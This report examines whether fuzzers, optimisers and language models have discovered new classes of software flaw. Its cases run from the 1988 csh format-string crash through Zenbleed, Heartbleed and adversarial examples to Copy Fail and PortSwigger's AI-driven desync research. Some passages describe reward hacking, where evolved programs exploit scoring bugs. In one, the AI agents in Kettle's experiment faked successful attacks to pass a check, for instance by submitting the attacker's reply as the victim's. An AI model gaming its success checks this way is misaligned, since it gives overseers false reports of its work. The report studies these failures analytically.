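In 1988 random testing crashed a Unix shell through what programmers now call a format-string flaw, about eleven years before anyone publicly showed that such flaws were a security problem. An automated tool also found the AMD processor flaw Zenbleed. Another found Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within two weeks after a person had found it by reading the code. Two more candidates come from machine learning, where slightly altered images fooled neural networks but not people, and trained agents raised their scores by exploiting bugs. Not all of these involved a new class, and in every case people had to work out what the machine had found.

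### Zenbleed

Tavis Ormandy of Google, who had published the first parser bug after Shellshock, found Zenbleed by running random programs on AMD's Zen 2 processors. Ormandy points out in *Zenbleed* that manufacturers already fuzz their own chips extensively. He thinks he succeeded because he changed both the feedback and the oracle.

Like Revizor, Ormandy's fuzzer had no ordinary coverage feedback. He instead used the processor's performance counters, which record how often certain internal events happen, to guide it towards unusual instruction sequences. Without any hint from him, the fuzzer found an optimisation for merging parts of registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. Zenbleed turned out to depend on that optimisation.

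Crashes are a poor oracle for a processor because a random program may be supposed to crash. One existing method, Reversi, pairs every random instruction with its inverse, such as an addition with a subtraction, so any lasting change must be an error. That gets very complicated with the instruction set AMD and Intel use. Another method compares the processor with a second processor or a simulator. Ormandy instead compared each random program with a modified copy of itself. The copy contained extra instructions, such as `lfence`, that limit how far the processor can work ahead or out of order. He calls this oracle serialisation, and its rule is:

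**Final state after program P = final state after the serialised copy of P**

This general oracle checks only final results, so it misses leaks that leave traces only in the cache. It could detect Zenbleed because that bug put the wrong data directly into a register.

The flaw involves registers that hold 256 bits, of which programs often use only the lower half. An instruction called `vzeroupper` sets the upper half to zero. It can go wrong as follows:

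1. The processor has no fixed location for each register. It keeps a table that links each register to space in a shared pool, the register file.
2. To set the upper half of a register to zero, the processor doesn't store any zeros. It sets a flag in the table and releases the space.
3. Suppose the processor mispredicts a branch and runs `vzeroupper` when it shouldn't have. Other work on the same core can now take the released space.
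4. The processor notices its mistake and clears the flag. The register's upper half is linked to its old space again, which may now contain another program's data.

An attacker can then read that data like any other register value. Common functions that measure, copy and compare text use these registers, so passwords and keys pass through them constantly. Programs on the same core share the register file even if they run in separate virtual machines. Ormandy's fastest version leaked about 30 kilobits per second from each core, enough to capture passwords as users logged in.

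The fuzzer's mismatch showed only that a program and its copy had finished in different states. The cause could have been a calculation error that was useless to an attacker. Ormandy and his colleagues worked out that the flaw occurred when the merge optimisation, a change in the register's location and a mispredicted `vzeroupper` all happened within a short time of each other. Ormandy then wrote code that triggered it on purpose. He credits Josh Eads with helping to analyse the bug and says he couldn't have found it without Eduardo Vela Nava and Alexandra Sandulescu.

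Zenbleed is probably a new class, though this is debatable, and it is so narrow that it makes a weak counterexample. The MDS attacks had shown in 2019 that processors could expose leftover data from their internal buffers. In 2022 researchers described ÆPIC Leak, an Intel flaw that returned leftover data directly, with no need to time the cache. Ormandy himself compares Zenbleed to a use-after-free, the mistake of using memory that a program has already released. But a tester following the MDS method would have provoked a faulty read and then examined the cache, and one who knew about use-after-free bugs would have checked a program's memory. Neither description would have led them to examine how a processor undoes a register instruction.

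AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update, and no well-known variant has followed. Later in 2023, Google used the same general oracle to find Reptar, an Intel flaw in which a redundant prefix on a copying instruction made the processor behave erratically. Reptar has a different mechanism, so it isn't a variant of Zenbleed, but it shows that the oracle can expose more than one kind of failure.

### A crash in the C shell

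The Wisconsin fuzzing experiments began after rain during a storm affected the phone line that one of the researchers was using to log in from home, and the resulting stray characters crashed several standard programs. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how the researchers then fed random characters to 88 programs on seven versions of Unix. The programs they crashed included csh, the C shell.

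In csh, an exclamation mark followed by some text repeats the last command that began with that text. The random input included this string:

`!o%8f`

No earlier command began with `o%8f`, so csh prepared the error message `o%8f: Event not found.` and passed it to `printf`, the standard C function for printing text. But `printf` treats its first argument as a format string, in which codes beginning with a percent sign stand for values that the program supplies separately. The code `%8f` stands for a decimal number. csh hadn't supplied one, so `printf` tried to use a number that wasn't there, and the VAX version of csh crashed.

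After finding this string, the researchers wrote another by hand, `!o%888888888f`. It made most versions of csh print spaces almost endlessly, because `printf` was padding its output to a width of 888,888,888 characters.

The fuzzer didn't need to produce exactly `!o%8f`. With 95 printable characters, a particular sequence of five would appear at only one position in about 7.7 billion (95⁵). But if we simplify by assuming that only the exclamation mark, the percent sign and the `f` matter, one position in 857,375 (95³) would work, and an input of 100,000 random characters would have about an 11% chance of containing a suitable string.

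Miller and colleagues correctly explained that csh assumed any error message was safe to print, and they suggested replacing `printf` with a simpler function that prints text as it is. But they classified the crash under "interaction effects" and blamed an unusual interaction between two parts of csh and "a little careless programming". They didn't mention attackers, although elsewhere in the study they called buffer overflows a potential security hole. None of their eight guidelines for programmers warns against using input as a format string. The textbook chapter *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025) still doesn't list the mistake among the causes of the crashes.

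One likely reason is that the crash looked harmless. People who type into their own shell can already run any command they like, so they gain nothing by crashing it. The same mistake is much more dangerous in a server that handles text from strangers.

Tymm Twillman found a format string bug in September 1999 while checking the source code of ProFTPD, a file transfer server. His attack used `%n`, a code that makes `printf` and related functions write the number of characters produced so far to a memory address that the program is supposed to supply. In *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*, Twillman (1999) sent a request to list files that contained the address where the server kept the current user's ID. Other codes in the request made the function step through memory until it reached that address, and a number padded to a very large width raised the character count until its lowest bytes rolled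 over to zero. `%n` then changed the user ID to 0, which on Unix belongs to the administrator.

Wide recognition took another nine months. In June 2000, programs appeared that let attackers take full remote control of machines running WU-FTPD, a popular file server, through a similar flaw that was more than six years old. In *FormatGuard*, Cowan, Barringer and colleagues call format bugs "a major new class of vulnerabilities" and describe a "sudden realization" that such input was unsafe. A table in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities* (scut, 2001) dates the first publication to June 1999, slightly before Twillman's post, but it too dates the realisation of the danger to June 2000.

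After that, the search for variants went quickly. In September 2000 a contributor to the Bugtraq security mailing list reported finding several serious bugs in one evening with a single command, which listed every line of C code that mentioned the logging function `syslog`. In *Format strings* (Chris, 2000), he called this "a trivial and almost automated effort". Such simple searches miss cases where the input passes through other functions first. *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities* (Shankar, 2001) gives the example of WU-FTPD, where the faulty call and the function that finally used the format string were in different files. Cowan and colleagues instead changed `printf` to stop a program if the format string called for more values than the programmer had supplied, which blocked six of the eight real attacks they tried. Common compilers now warn programmers about many of these mistakes.

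The C shell crash is the clearest weak counterexample. The researchers chose the programs and supplied the oracle, but it was only the general rule that a crash or hang counts as a failure, and random input produced the first known instance. It makes little difference whether people recognised the class in 1989, when Miller and colleagues explained the mechanism, or in 1999, when Twillman showed what an attacker could do with it, because the automated search had already produced an example.

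But that example doesn't seem to have led anyone to the later discoveries. Twillman found his flaw by reading code, and Cowan and colleagues called it the first known discovery of a format bug. The fuzzing study got credit much later, for example in Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018). This is good evidence that the historical record understates how often tools find a new class first. It also shows that finding the first instance may contribute little if nobody sees its importance.

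### Heartbleed

Heartbleed can be credited jointly to a person and a tool more plausibly than most flaws can. It was in OpenSSL's handling of heartbeats, short messages that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the other computer sends the same data back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent tens of thousands, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in the other computer's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

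*How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that Neel Mehta and his team at Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014 while reviewing source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, or 3 April according to Codenomicon's *The Heartbleed Bug*. They were improving SafeGuard, a feature of their testing tool that looked for privacy leaks, faulty certificate checks and ways to bypass authentication. Codenomicon's chief executive, David Chartier, described the general method in International Business Times' *Heartbleed Bug*: "We attack the software with unexpected messages and see how it reacts."

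SafeGuard's focus on leaks mattered because a server attacked through Heartbleed usually keeps running normally, so the crash-or-hang rule would miss the flaw.

Heartbleed would not be a counterexample even if Codenomicon had found it first. It could do exceptional damage, but it was an ordinary buffer over-read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Wheeler points out that this weakness was well known and that many tools looked specifically for mistakes of this general type. A tester who had read about over-reads would have known to send a message with a false length and see how much came back.

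Heartbleed also shows that tools can miss a known class for years. The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL since March 2012, and people routinely ran analysis tools on the code. Several commercial tools couldn't follow the data through OpenSSL's many layers of indirection. One of them found the flaw after engineers at its maker, GrammaTech, turned on a slower analysis for the relevant code, but they already knew where to look. Measuring test coverage wouldn't have helped much, because the flaw was a missing check and coverage tools only report on code that exists.

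Coverity, whose code analyser had missed Heartbleed, then began adding rules to find similar flaws. In 2015 Hanno Böck showed that AFL, combined with AddressSanitizer, could find Heartbleed within hours.

### Adversarial examples

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and several universities published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to find small changes that made a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. In some of their examples the changes were too small for a person to see, yet the network labelled a variety of objects as ostriches. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

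For an original image x and a chosen wrong label, the search looked for a change r that made this quantity as small as possible:

**c × size(r) + loss(x + r, wrong label)**

The loss was low when the network confidently gave the wrong label, and the number c set how heavily the search penalised large changes. The search also had to keep every pixel within its permitted range. The computer could calculate how each pixel affected the loss, so it could adjust all the pixels together instead of trying random changes.

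In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation for why such small changes work. Suppose part of a network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, and the attacker moves every value by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Each change is hard to see, but together they can change the label.

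Goodfellow has said in lectures that Szegedy wanted to know how networks recognise objects and wasn't looking for a security flaw. Szegedy expected an image pushed from one category towards another to look visibly more like the second. By that account, the optimiser produced something people had not anticipated. But researchers chose the networks, wrote the formula, and recognised that the result was a general problem when the same images also fooled other networks.

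But people had been studying how to evade classifiers for years. Spammers were already disguising their messages when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed their contest with spam filters in 2004. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described how an attacker could query a filter to find a message it would let through. Battista Biggio and colleagues came closest in September 2013, three months before Szegedy's paper. They used the slope of a classifier's score to work out how to change an input, while limiting how far it could move from the original. They applied this to malicious PDF files and images of handwritten digits, and the types of classifier they tested included a neural network.

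A competent tester who read that description would have had something definite to try on any image classifier. Szegedy and colleagues probably didn't rely on it, and it would not have led people to expect their two findings, that invisible changes could fool accurate modern networks and that the same changes often worked on separately trained ones. But whether a class is new depends on what had been published, not on what a particular team knew, so adversarial examples are best counted as a striking extension of a known class. They are a weak counterexample only if "invisible changes to images" counts as a class of its own.

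Since then, automated attacks have produced enormous numbers of adversarial examples, and defences have often failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making the slope hard to calculate. The researchers found ways round this and defeated six completely and the other partly. Training a network on adversarial examples has worked better, but it usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary images and doesn't remove the problem.

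### Agents that exploited bugs

Some automated searches have found software bugs that they weren't designed to find. In an evolutionary search, a computer generates many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and makes altered copies of those. If some candidates score highly by exploiting a bug in the scoring program, they and their altered copies can replace the other candidates.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects surprising results from evolutionary searches. In one example, Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands. The simulator penalised large forces on the plane. Some programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded it as zero and gave them a perfect score. In another example, students wrote programs to play a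 form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved program often won by placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store the huge board this required, ran out of memory and crashed.

Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported a similar result in 2018 with the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character changes the colour of platforms by jumping on them. They used a simple evolutionary method to train neural networks to play. One network finished the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. The game stayed on that level, made the platforms blink and kept adding points until the score was close to a million. The researchers didn't know why. The exploit was unreliable, since the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs.

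Classified as software flaws, these cases don't add a new class. Feldt's case was a numerical overflow, which programmers had known about for decades, and the noughts-and-crosses programs ran out of memory. Nobody has publicly identified the mistake in Q\*bert, so nobody can use it to look for others like it.

The flaw can also be treated as a weakness of the search itself, because an optimiser will exploit a fault in whatever scores it. People now call this reward hacking or specification gaming. On this view, the Q\*bert result was a variant, since the idea was already old by 2018. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that swam and walked, warned in 1994 that they would exploit any bug that gave them free energy, even rounding errors. A decade earlier, Douglas Lenat had described a related problem in Eurisko, a program that invented and rated its own rules of thumb. One rule gained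 a high rating by adding its name to the list of creators of other valuable rules.

Eurisko's case, or an earlier one like it, is a weak counterexample to the pattern of people discovering a kind of failure first. The program produced the failure, and a person then saw what had gone wrong. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that a machine might achieve the purpose people gave it rather than the one they wanted, but his warning was too general for a tester to work out what to try.

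It is an odd counterexample, though, because the search wasn't testing anything. In these cases the failure scored as a success, and people noticed the problem only when they looked at what the program was doing. The first instance was also almost bound to come from a machine, since this kind of failure can't happen without one.

The class has since become a standard concern in machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included reward hacking in its short list of research problems, and in 2018 Victoria Krakovna began a public collection that now contains dozens of examples. Developers can often fix a given simulator or scoring rule, but further training may then expose a different fault.

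### How many counterexamples are there?

Under this report's definition of a class, there are four counterexamples, all weak: format-string flaws, Zenbleed, TSA and reward hacking. The format-string case, a C shell crash, is the best supported. Zenbleed and TSA count only if narrow processor mechanisms are treated as classes, and reward hacking came from systems that weren't searching for flaws. Gavin Lowe's 1995 attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to prove their identities to each other, relied on an intruder relaying messages between two parties, which people already knew was possible. It is sometimes cited as another counterexample because Lowe used an automated checker.

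If the classes were defined more broadly, all four examples could count as variants of known classes. scut describes format-string flaws as one of many "channeling problems", in which a system sends data and commands through the same channel and confuses them. The old telephone network had the same problem, and callers could take control of a line by playing the tones that the equipment used for its own signals. On that view, the C shell crash was a variant of something people understood before fuzzing existed. Under similarly broad classes, Zenbleed and TSA would both be cases of processors exposing leftover data, and reward hacking would be one of the many ways to exploit a badly chosen target, as people already do.

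Defining classes more narrowly adds cases. Adversarial examples would count, and so would zero dividend injection, the division leak that Revizor found. That makes six, and someone arguing for automated search could find more. But narrower classes would also increase the number of discoveries by people, because Foreshadow and Spectre variant 4 would each become a separate class. The total is a poor measure of how often machines come first unless someone counts human and machine discoveries by the same rule.

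There are no strong counterexamples, however broadly or narrowly the classes are defined, because none of these systems could output a description of a mechanism that someone could use to search elsewhere. A fuzzer can save an input and an optimiser can return an image, but neither can produce an explanation. Language models can produce explanations, so cases in which one took part, such as Shared-Parser Confusion, need separate treatment.

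| Case | Who or what produced the first instance | Who chose the target and the oracle | Who recognised the class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-string flaw in csh | Random input | Miller and colleagues; crash or hang | Miller and colleagues as a bug, Twillman as a security flaw | Weak counterexample |
| Zenbleed | Fuzzer | Ormandy; comparison with a serialised copy | Ormandy and colleagues | Weak counterexample, narrow class |
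| TSA | Revizor | Microsoft, ETH Zurich and others; a contract on leaks | AMD's engineers | Weak counterexample, narrow class |
| Heartbleed | A person, then a testing tool | Google's reviewers; Codenomicon's engineers | Already known | Not a counterexample |
| Adversarial examples | Numerical optimisation | Szegedy and colleagues; a wrong label after a small change | Earlier researchers on evasion | Weak counterexample only if drawn narrowly |
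| Reward hacking | Programs maximising a score | Programmers chose the task; people noticed the failure | Lenat, Sims and others | Weak counterexample, though not from a search for flaws |

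## Can language models discover new classes of software flaw?

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and by 2026 the best ones could search code for flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, does this. The model reads a program's code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, tests them and writes a report. Because a model can also explain what it finds, it could in principle provide a strong counterexample. So far, models have mostly found known kinds of flaw, in record numbers, but one case from August 2026 comes close to a strong counterexample.

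### Copy Fail

The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April 2026. On most Linux machines, the flaw let anyone with an ordinary account take control of the machine.

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in an area of memory called the page cache, and programs normally read those copies instead of the disk. A user with read-only access to a file must therefore never be able to change its cached copy. But the `splice` system call saves time by passing a reference to the cached data instead of duplicating it. With Copy Fail, a user could pass such a reference to the kernel's encryption code, which then wrote four bytes of the user's choosing into the cached copy. The file on disk stayed the same, but programs that read the file through the cache got the altered version.

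Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, traces the flaw to changes over six years, each reasonable by itself:

- In 2011, developers added an encryption routine that used its caller's output area as scratch space. Only the kernel called the routine, so this did no harm.
- In 2015, ordinary programs gained access to routines of this kind and could give them cached file data as input. A rewrite that year also made the routine write four bytes past the end of its output. Input and output were still separate, so the stray bytes landed in the user's own memory.
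- In 2017, an optimisation combined the input and output. The stray bytes could now land in a cached file.

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, had already mapped the ways an ordinary program could reach the kernel's encryption code. He realised that `splice` could deliver cached files to it, and suspected that few people had looked for flaws that depend on where a piece of memory came from. Theori's researchers then ran their AI auditing tool, Xint Code, on that code. They told it to examine every path a user's program could reach, and added one sentence about what `splice` could deliver. The scan took about an hour. Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found, and the others included a second way to gain administrator rights.

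This fits the pattern, since a person suspected a type of flaw and a tool then found it. But Lee's hint didn't mention the stray write or the 2017 optimisation, and the tool had to connect the two. Im doesn't describe a scan without the hint, so it is unclear how much difference the hint made.

Nobody had to write a specific check for this flaw, either. The kernel was writing to valid memory, so a sanitizer would normally not have reported it. Xint Code could flag the write because a language model can judge from the code what ought not to happen. It can therefore find some of the errors that kernel fuzzers such as syzkaller miss because they cause no visible symptom. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, gives other examples. AI tools can notice that code contradicts its own comments or breaks the rules of the network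 protocol it is meant to follow.

Language models' judgement still needs checking. The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

### From Dirty Pipe to Fragnesia

A similar Linux flaw, Dirty Pipe, became public in 2022. It also involved `splice` and let users change the cached copy of a file they could only read, but its cause lay in the flags that the kernel keeps for pipes, the channels that carry data between programs. A tester who knew about Dirty Pipe had reason to suspect `splice`, but no particular reason to inspect the scratch space of an encryption routine. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* suggests that reviewers missed the newer flaws because they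 check such code mainly for cryptographic correctness and don't ask where the memory came from.

Whether Copy Fail began a new class is debatable. The general mistake is that kernel code changes data in place without checking whether the data belongs to a shared, cached file. If a tester could have learned to look for that mistake from the published accounts of Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail was a variant. Otherwise, Lee's suspicion was the first outline of the class. In both cases, a person had the general idea before the tool found the flaw.

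More flaws followed within two weeks. Copy Fail prompted a search by Hyunwoo Kim, who privately reported two of them on 29 and 30 April, within about a day of Theori's disclosure. Copy Fail's fix had been in the public kernel code since 1 April, so Kim may have had longer to study it. The two flaws are known as Dirty Frag. One is in IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other is in RxRPC, a protocol used by a networked file system. In both, the kernel decrypts a packet in place even if the packet's contents are part of a cached file.

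Rice (2026) writes in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* that Kuan-Ting Chen also reported the problem on 30 April. Rice says that AI helped discover Dirty Frag but does not say what the AI did.

Kim had agreed to wait until 12 May before publishing, but an exploit for one of the flaws appeared on 7 May. Rice describes this as a breach of the agreed secrecy. SiCk wrote the exploit, and *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) says it came from reading the fix, which kernel developers had already posted in public. According to SiCk, the kernel security developer Brad Spengler had publicly called that fix "copyfail-class". People who knew this class of flaw could recognise a new instance by reading its fix.

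Fragnesia followed on 13 May. William Bowling found it with V12, a team that uses AI agents in its research. V12 assigned it to the same class as Dirty Frag and said that it extends a broader class that includes Dirty Pipe, in an announcement that James (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list as *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. The proposed fix made the kernel keep a marker for shared data when it merges pieces of packets. Kim argued that the patch for Dirty Frag had accidentally made Fragnesia possible, and that kernels were therefore exposed for only about nine days, but V12 claimed that every version affected by Dirty Frag was vulnerable.

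V12 soon published another flaw, PinTheft. Rice groups it with the others because it too lets a user overwrite a cached file. The flaw occurs because the kernel miscounts the uses of a piece of memory and releases it too early, which is an old and familiar mistake. PinTheft has the same consequence as Copy Fail but a different cause, so it isn't a variant under the definition used here.

Rice also mentions a public exploit that was meant to attack Fragnesia but actually used a flaw nobody had reported. Its author had apparently produced a new instance without noticing.

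In these cases, it is harder to separate people's contributions from those of their tools. In 2014 Zalewski could say which bash flaws he knew about and which ones AFL had found. The public accounts of Dirty Frag and Fragnesia credit a person or a team, assisted by AI, which only partly answers the first attribution question.

### An experiment in inventing attacks

James Kettle, director of research at the web-security company PortSwigger, tested more directly whether AI could come up with something new. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, a system he presented in August. He gave it a subject he had studied for four years, so that he could tell a new idea from an obscure old one.

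The subject was HTTP desync attacks. Many websites have a front-end server that passes visitors' requests to a back-end server over a shared connection. The requests arrive as a continuous stream, so both servers have to place the end of each request at the same point. If they don't, the end of an attacker's request can become the start of another visitor's. The attacker may then be able to change the other visitor's request or receive the reply meant for that visitor.

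Kettle modelled the system on the way he works himself. It has four stages:

1. In the ideation stage, a language model proposes techniques that might confuse a server.
2. In the evaluation stage, ordinary code tries them on live websites whose owners have authorised security testing.
3. In the weaponisation stage, AI agents try to show that a working technique could do real harm.
4. In the cascade stage, each success becomes raw material for further ideas.

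When Kettle simply asked the model for new techniques, most of its answers were old, and many looked as if they came straight from his own publications. He therefore split 138 of the standards documents that define web and email protocols into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model proposed one to five techniques for each fragment, and 30,000 techniques were left after the system removed duplicates. The fragments served much like seeds in fuzzing, because each one started the search from a different place.

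The system tried the techniques on 30,000 websites. For each test, it first sent an ordinary request that always got the same reply. It then sent a candidate technique over a separate connection and checked whether the reply to the ordinary request changed. This is a general oracle because any change in the reply counts, whatever the new reply looks like. Kettle chose it so the system could detect kinds of desync he didn't know existed. A second round of tests then checked whether a success matched a known kind.

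The search found roughly 700 vulnerable targets, equivalent to about 2% of the sites. The most productive technique came from a line about a content type that servers use when they send several parts of a file in one response. The model put this content type in a request instead. Over 200 websites, running several makes of server, were vulnerable to this technique. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that line, because it was about responses.

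By the rule used here, nearly all of these finds are variants. The techniques were new, but testers already knew to look for disagreements about where a request ends. The experiment does show that a model can produce ideas within a known class of flaw that the leading specialist in that class had missed.

The test code held the system back at least as much as the model did. A bug in Kettle's code was breaking every request of a certain form, and when he fixed it, many techniques that the model had proposed months earlier turned out to work. The agents in the third stage also found ways to pass the check for a successful attack without carrying one out, for example by submitting the attacker's reply as the victim's. The false successes stopped only after Kettle added more fixed checks outside the agents' control.

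One find may go beyond the known class. After a lucky accident revealed a memory leak on one site, Kettle added a check for replies that mixed text with binary data in a suspicious way. The check flagged a site that was sending two different responses to a single request, which he calls response forking. It could cause the same kind of harm as a desync attack, but the servers don't have to disagree about the length of anything. The system produced the first instance, while Kettle supplied the check and worked out what was happening. That would make response forking a weak counterexample, like those that earlier tools found, but he hasn't yet found a site where an attacker could exploit it.

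### Could a model reinvent an unpublished technique?

Before building the system, Kettle tested whether language models could come up with something he had invented but never published. They couldn't have learned it from their training text, so to answer correctly they would have to rediscover it.

The technique detects whether a front-end server rewrites parts of a request before passing it on. Almost every server rejects a header, one of the labelled lines at the start of a request, if it is too long. If the front end replaces some characters with longer ones, the request reaches the back end's limit sooner than it should. A tester can measure how much the front end has added by finding the length at which the back end starts refusing requests.

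| What Kettle asked | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How to detect that a front end is changing its input | The best from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time | 0% |
| The same for one kind of text, with a common but less useful method ruled out | The same | 5% |
| The narrower problem, with a related technique as inspiration | The same | 0% |
| The narrower problem, with a related technique as inspiration | Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

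The related technique had led Kettle to his invention. It also used a length limit, but it involved measuring response times too. The older models focused on the timing and missed the more general idea of using a limit to measure things. Kettle concluded that models should be given inspiration in very small pieces, which is why he cut up the standards documents. The newer models did better when given the same technique as a hint.

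Even the lower success rate could be useful in an automated search. If attempts are independent, 20 attempts at a 5% success rate have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once, and ten attempts at 30% have a 97% chance. Kettle could recognize the right answer because he already knew it, but a search for something unknown needs an oracle to tell right answers from wrong ones.

He also knew the answer when he narrowed the questions, and a researcher who didn't might not have chosen that sub-problem, excluded that method or supplied that hint. The technique is a way of investigating servers rather than a class of flaw, so the test measures a related kind of inventiveness. The result still counts against the idea that models can only repeat what they have read.

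### Shared-Parser Confusion

The system's most important idea came from the cascade stage. Kettle gave the model the evidence for each working technique and the fragment that inspired it, and asked for possible explanations and their wider implications. The model made useful small connections, but it struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. Two of its suggestions outside desync attacks were leads for further research. One concerned servers that copy part of a request into their reply, and the other caches that might store part of a file as if it were the whole. Kettle hasn't shown that either can do real harm.

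A third suggestion explained the technique that had worked on over 200 websites. The standards define that content type for responses, but servers were acting on it in requests. The model's proposed explanation was that "a parser that shares code between requests and responses will misapply it to requests". A parser is the part of a program that splits incoming text into its components. Some runs also produced the broader conclusion that a request might be able to exploit any feature meant for processing responses.

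Kettle named this Shared-Parser Confusion. Testers can look for it by putting features that belong in responses into requests. These features are promising targets because responses normally come from a website's own servers, so the programmers who wrote the code that handles them may not have expected hostile input. Bash's parser had a similar history before Shellshock. The idea also explained why Kettle had seen servers process a header for setting cookies when it arrived in a request, which had puzzled him because the header belongs only in responses.

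The closest earlier work Kettle could find was by the researcher Orange Tsai, on the Apache web server. Kettle considers the overlap partial because Tsai did not extend the idea to other servers.

| Attribution question | Answer for Shared-Parser Confusion |
|---|---|
| Who produced the first instance? | The system produced the instances behind the idea, but Kettle had seen unexplained examples before |
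| Who chose where to search? | Kettle, who picked the subject, the documents and the websites |
| Who supplied the oracle? | Kettle, with a general check for changed replies |
| Who recognised the class? | The model stated the mechanism, and Kettle saw its importance and validated it |

Because the model generated the explanation of the mechanism itself, Shared-Parser Confusion would be a strong counterexample, provided that the class is new and the system produced its first instance. The class is probably new, since Tsai's work would have led a tester to examine Apache but not the other servers. It is more doubtful that the system produced the first instance. If the cookie header was a case of the same mistake, Kettle had encountered the class years earlier without understanding it. The model would then have explained an example that a person already had, whereas in the C shell crash of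 1988 a machine produced an example whose importance people missed.

Another difficulty is that the model drew the broad conclusion only some of the time, and Kettle had to pick it out from many weaker suggestions. A system that proposes enough explanations will eventually propose a good one, so recognizing the good one is part of the discovery. But human researchers discard most of their ideas too, and the model's conclusion was specific and fitted evidence from working attacks.

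This is best described as a joint discovery. Kettle says much the same: "Neither of us would have discovered it alone." PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) calls it "a genuinely new class of vulnerability" and credits the result to a researcher taking part in the cascade. The case comes closer than any other here to being a clear, strong counterexample, though it isn't one.

So far the evidence comes from Kettle and his company. The case that this is a real and useful class will be much stronger if other researchers use the idea to find flaws in features unrelated to desync attacks.

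### Many more flaws, mostly of known kinds

The number of flaws that people find with AI has risen sharply. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows about 500 vulnerabilities for version 6.9 of the kernel, roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. The magazine attributes the rise to AI tools and points out that the rise is in the number of flaws found rather than introduced. Some may have been in the kernel for years.

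VEGA, the kernel-auditing tool, had found hundreds of valid bugs by July. Tan and a group of mostly student volunteers worked on fixes for more than 100 of them but couldn't keep up with the rest. They proposed a public dashboard modelled on syzbot's, with a limit on how many reports developers would receive. Each report would include a small program that triggers the bug, the change that probably introduced it and a suggested repair.

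Company software shows a similar increase. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large American firms early access to Mythos Preview. Those firms more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access. Outside researchers also lacked access. Those who had previously worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

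None of these totals measures novelty, because they count individual flaws, not classes. The weakness types attached to public records are not conclusive either, because an entirely new kind of flaw may get the nearest existing label.

Better evidence comes from developers who have read the reports. In the eight to ten months up to May 2026, AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer wrote that the tools find "the usual and established kind of errors we already know about", and that he had seen no new kinds. The Mythos scan used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to guide its search for variants. It found no memory errors in the roughly 178,000 lines of code it examined.

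Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reaches a similar conclusion about the Firefox browser. An early version of Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla found no category of flaw that people could find but the model could not. It also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability.

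That standard is stricter than the one used here. People could have found Zenbleed or TSA, but tools found the first instances. A flaw can belong to a new class and still be understandable once somebody explains it. Curl and Firefox are also among the most thoroughly tested programs. Both accounts date from the spring of 2026, before Kettle's experiment and before several stronger models were released.

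Google has published broader figures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the types of vulnerability that people discover as well as the pace. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the main comparison, which covers January to August 2026:

| | Probably found by AI | Others |
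|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |

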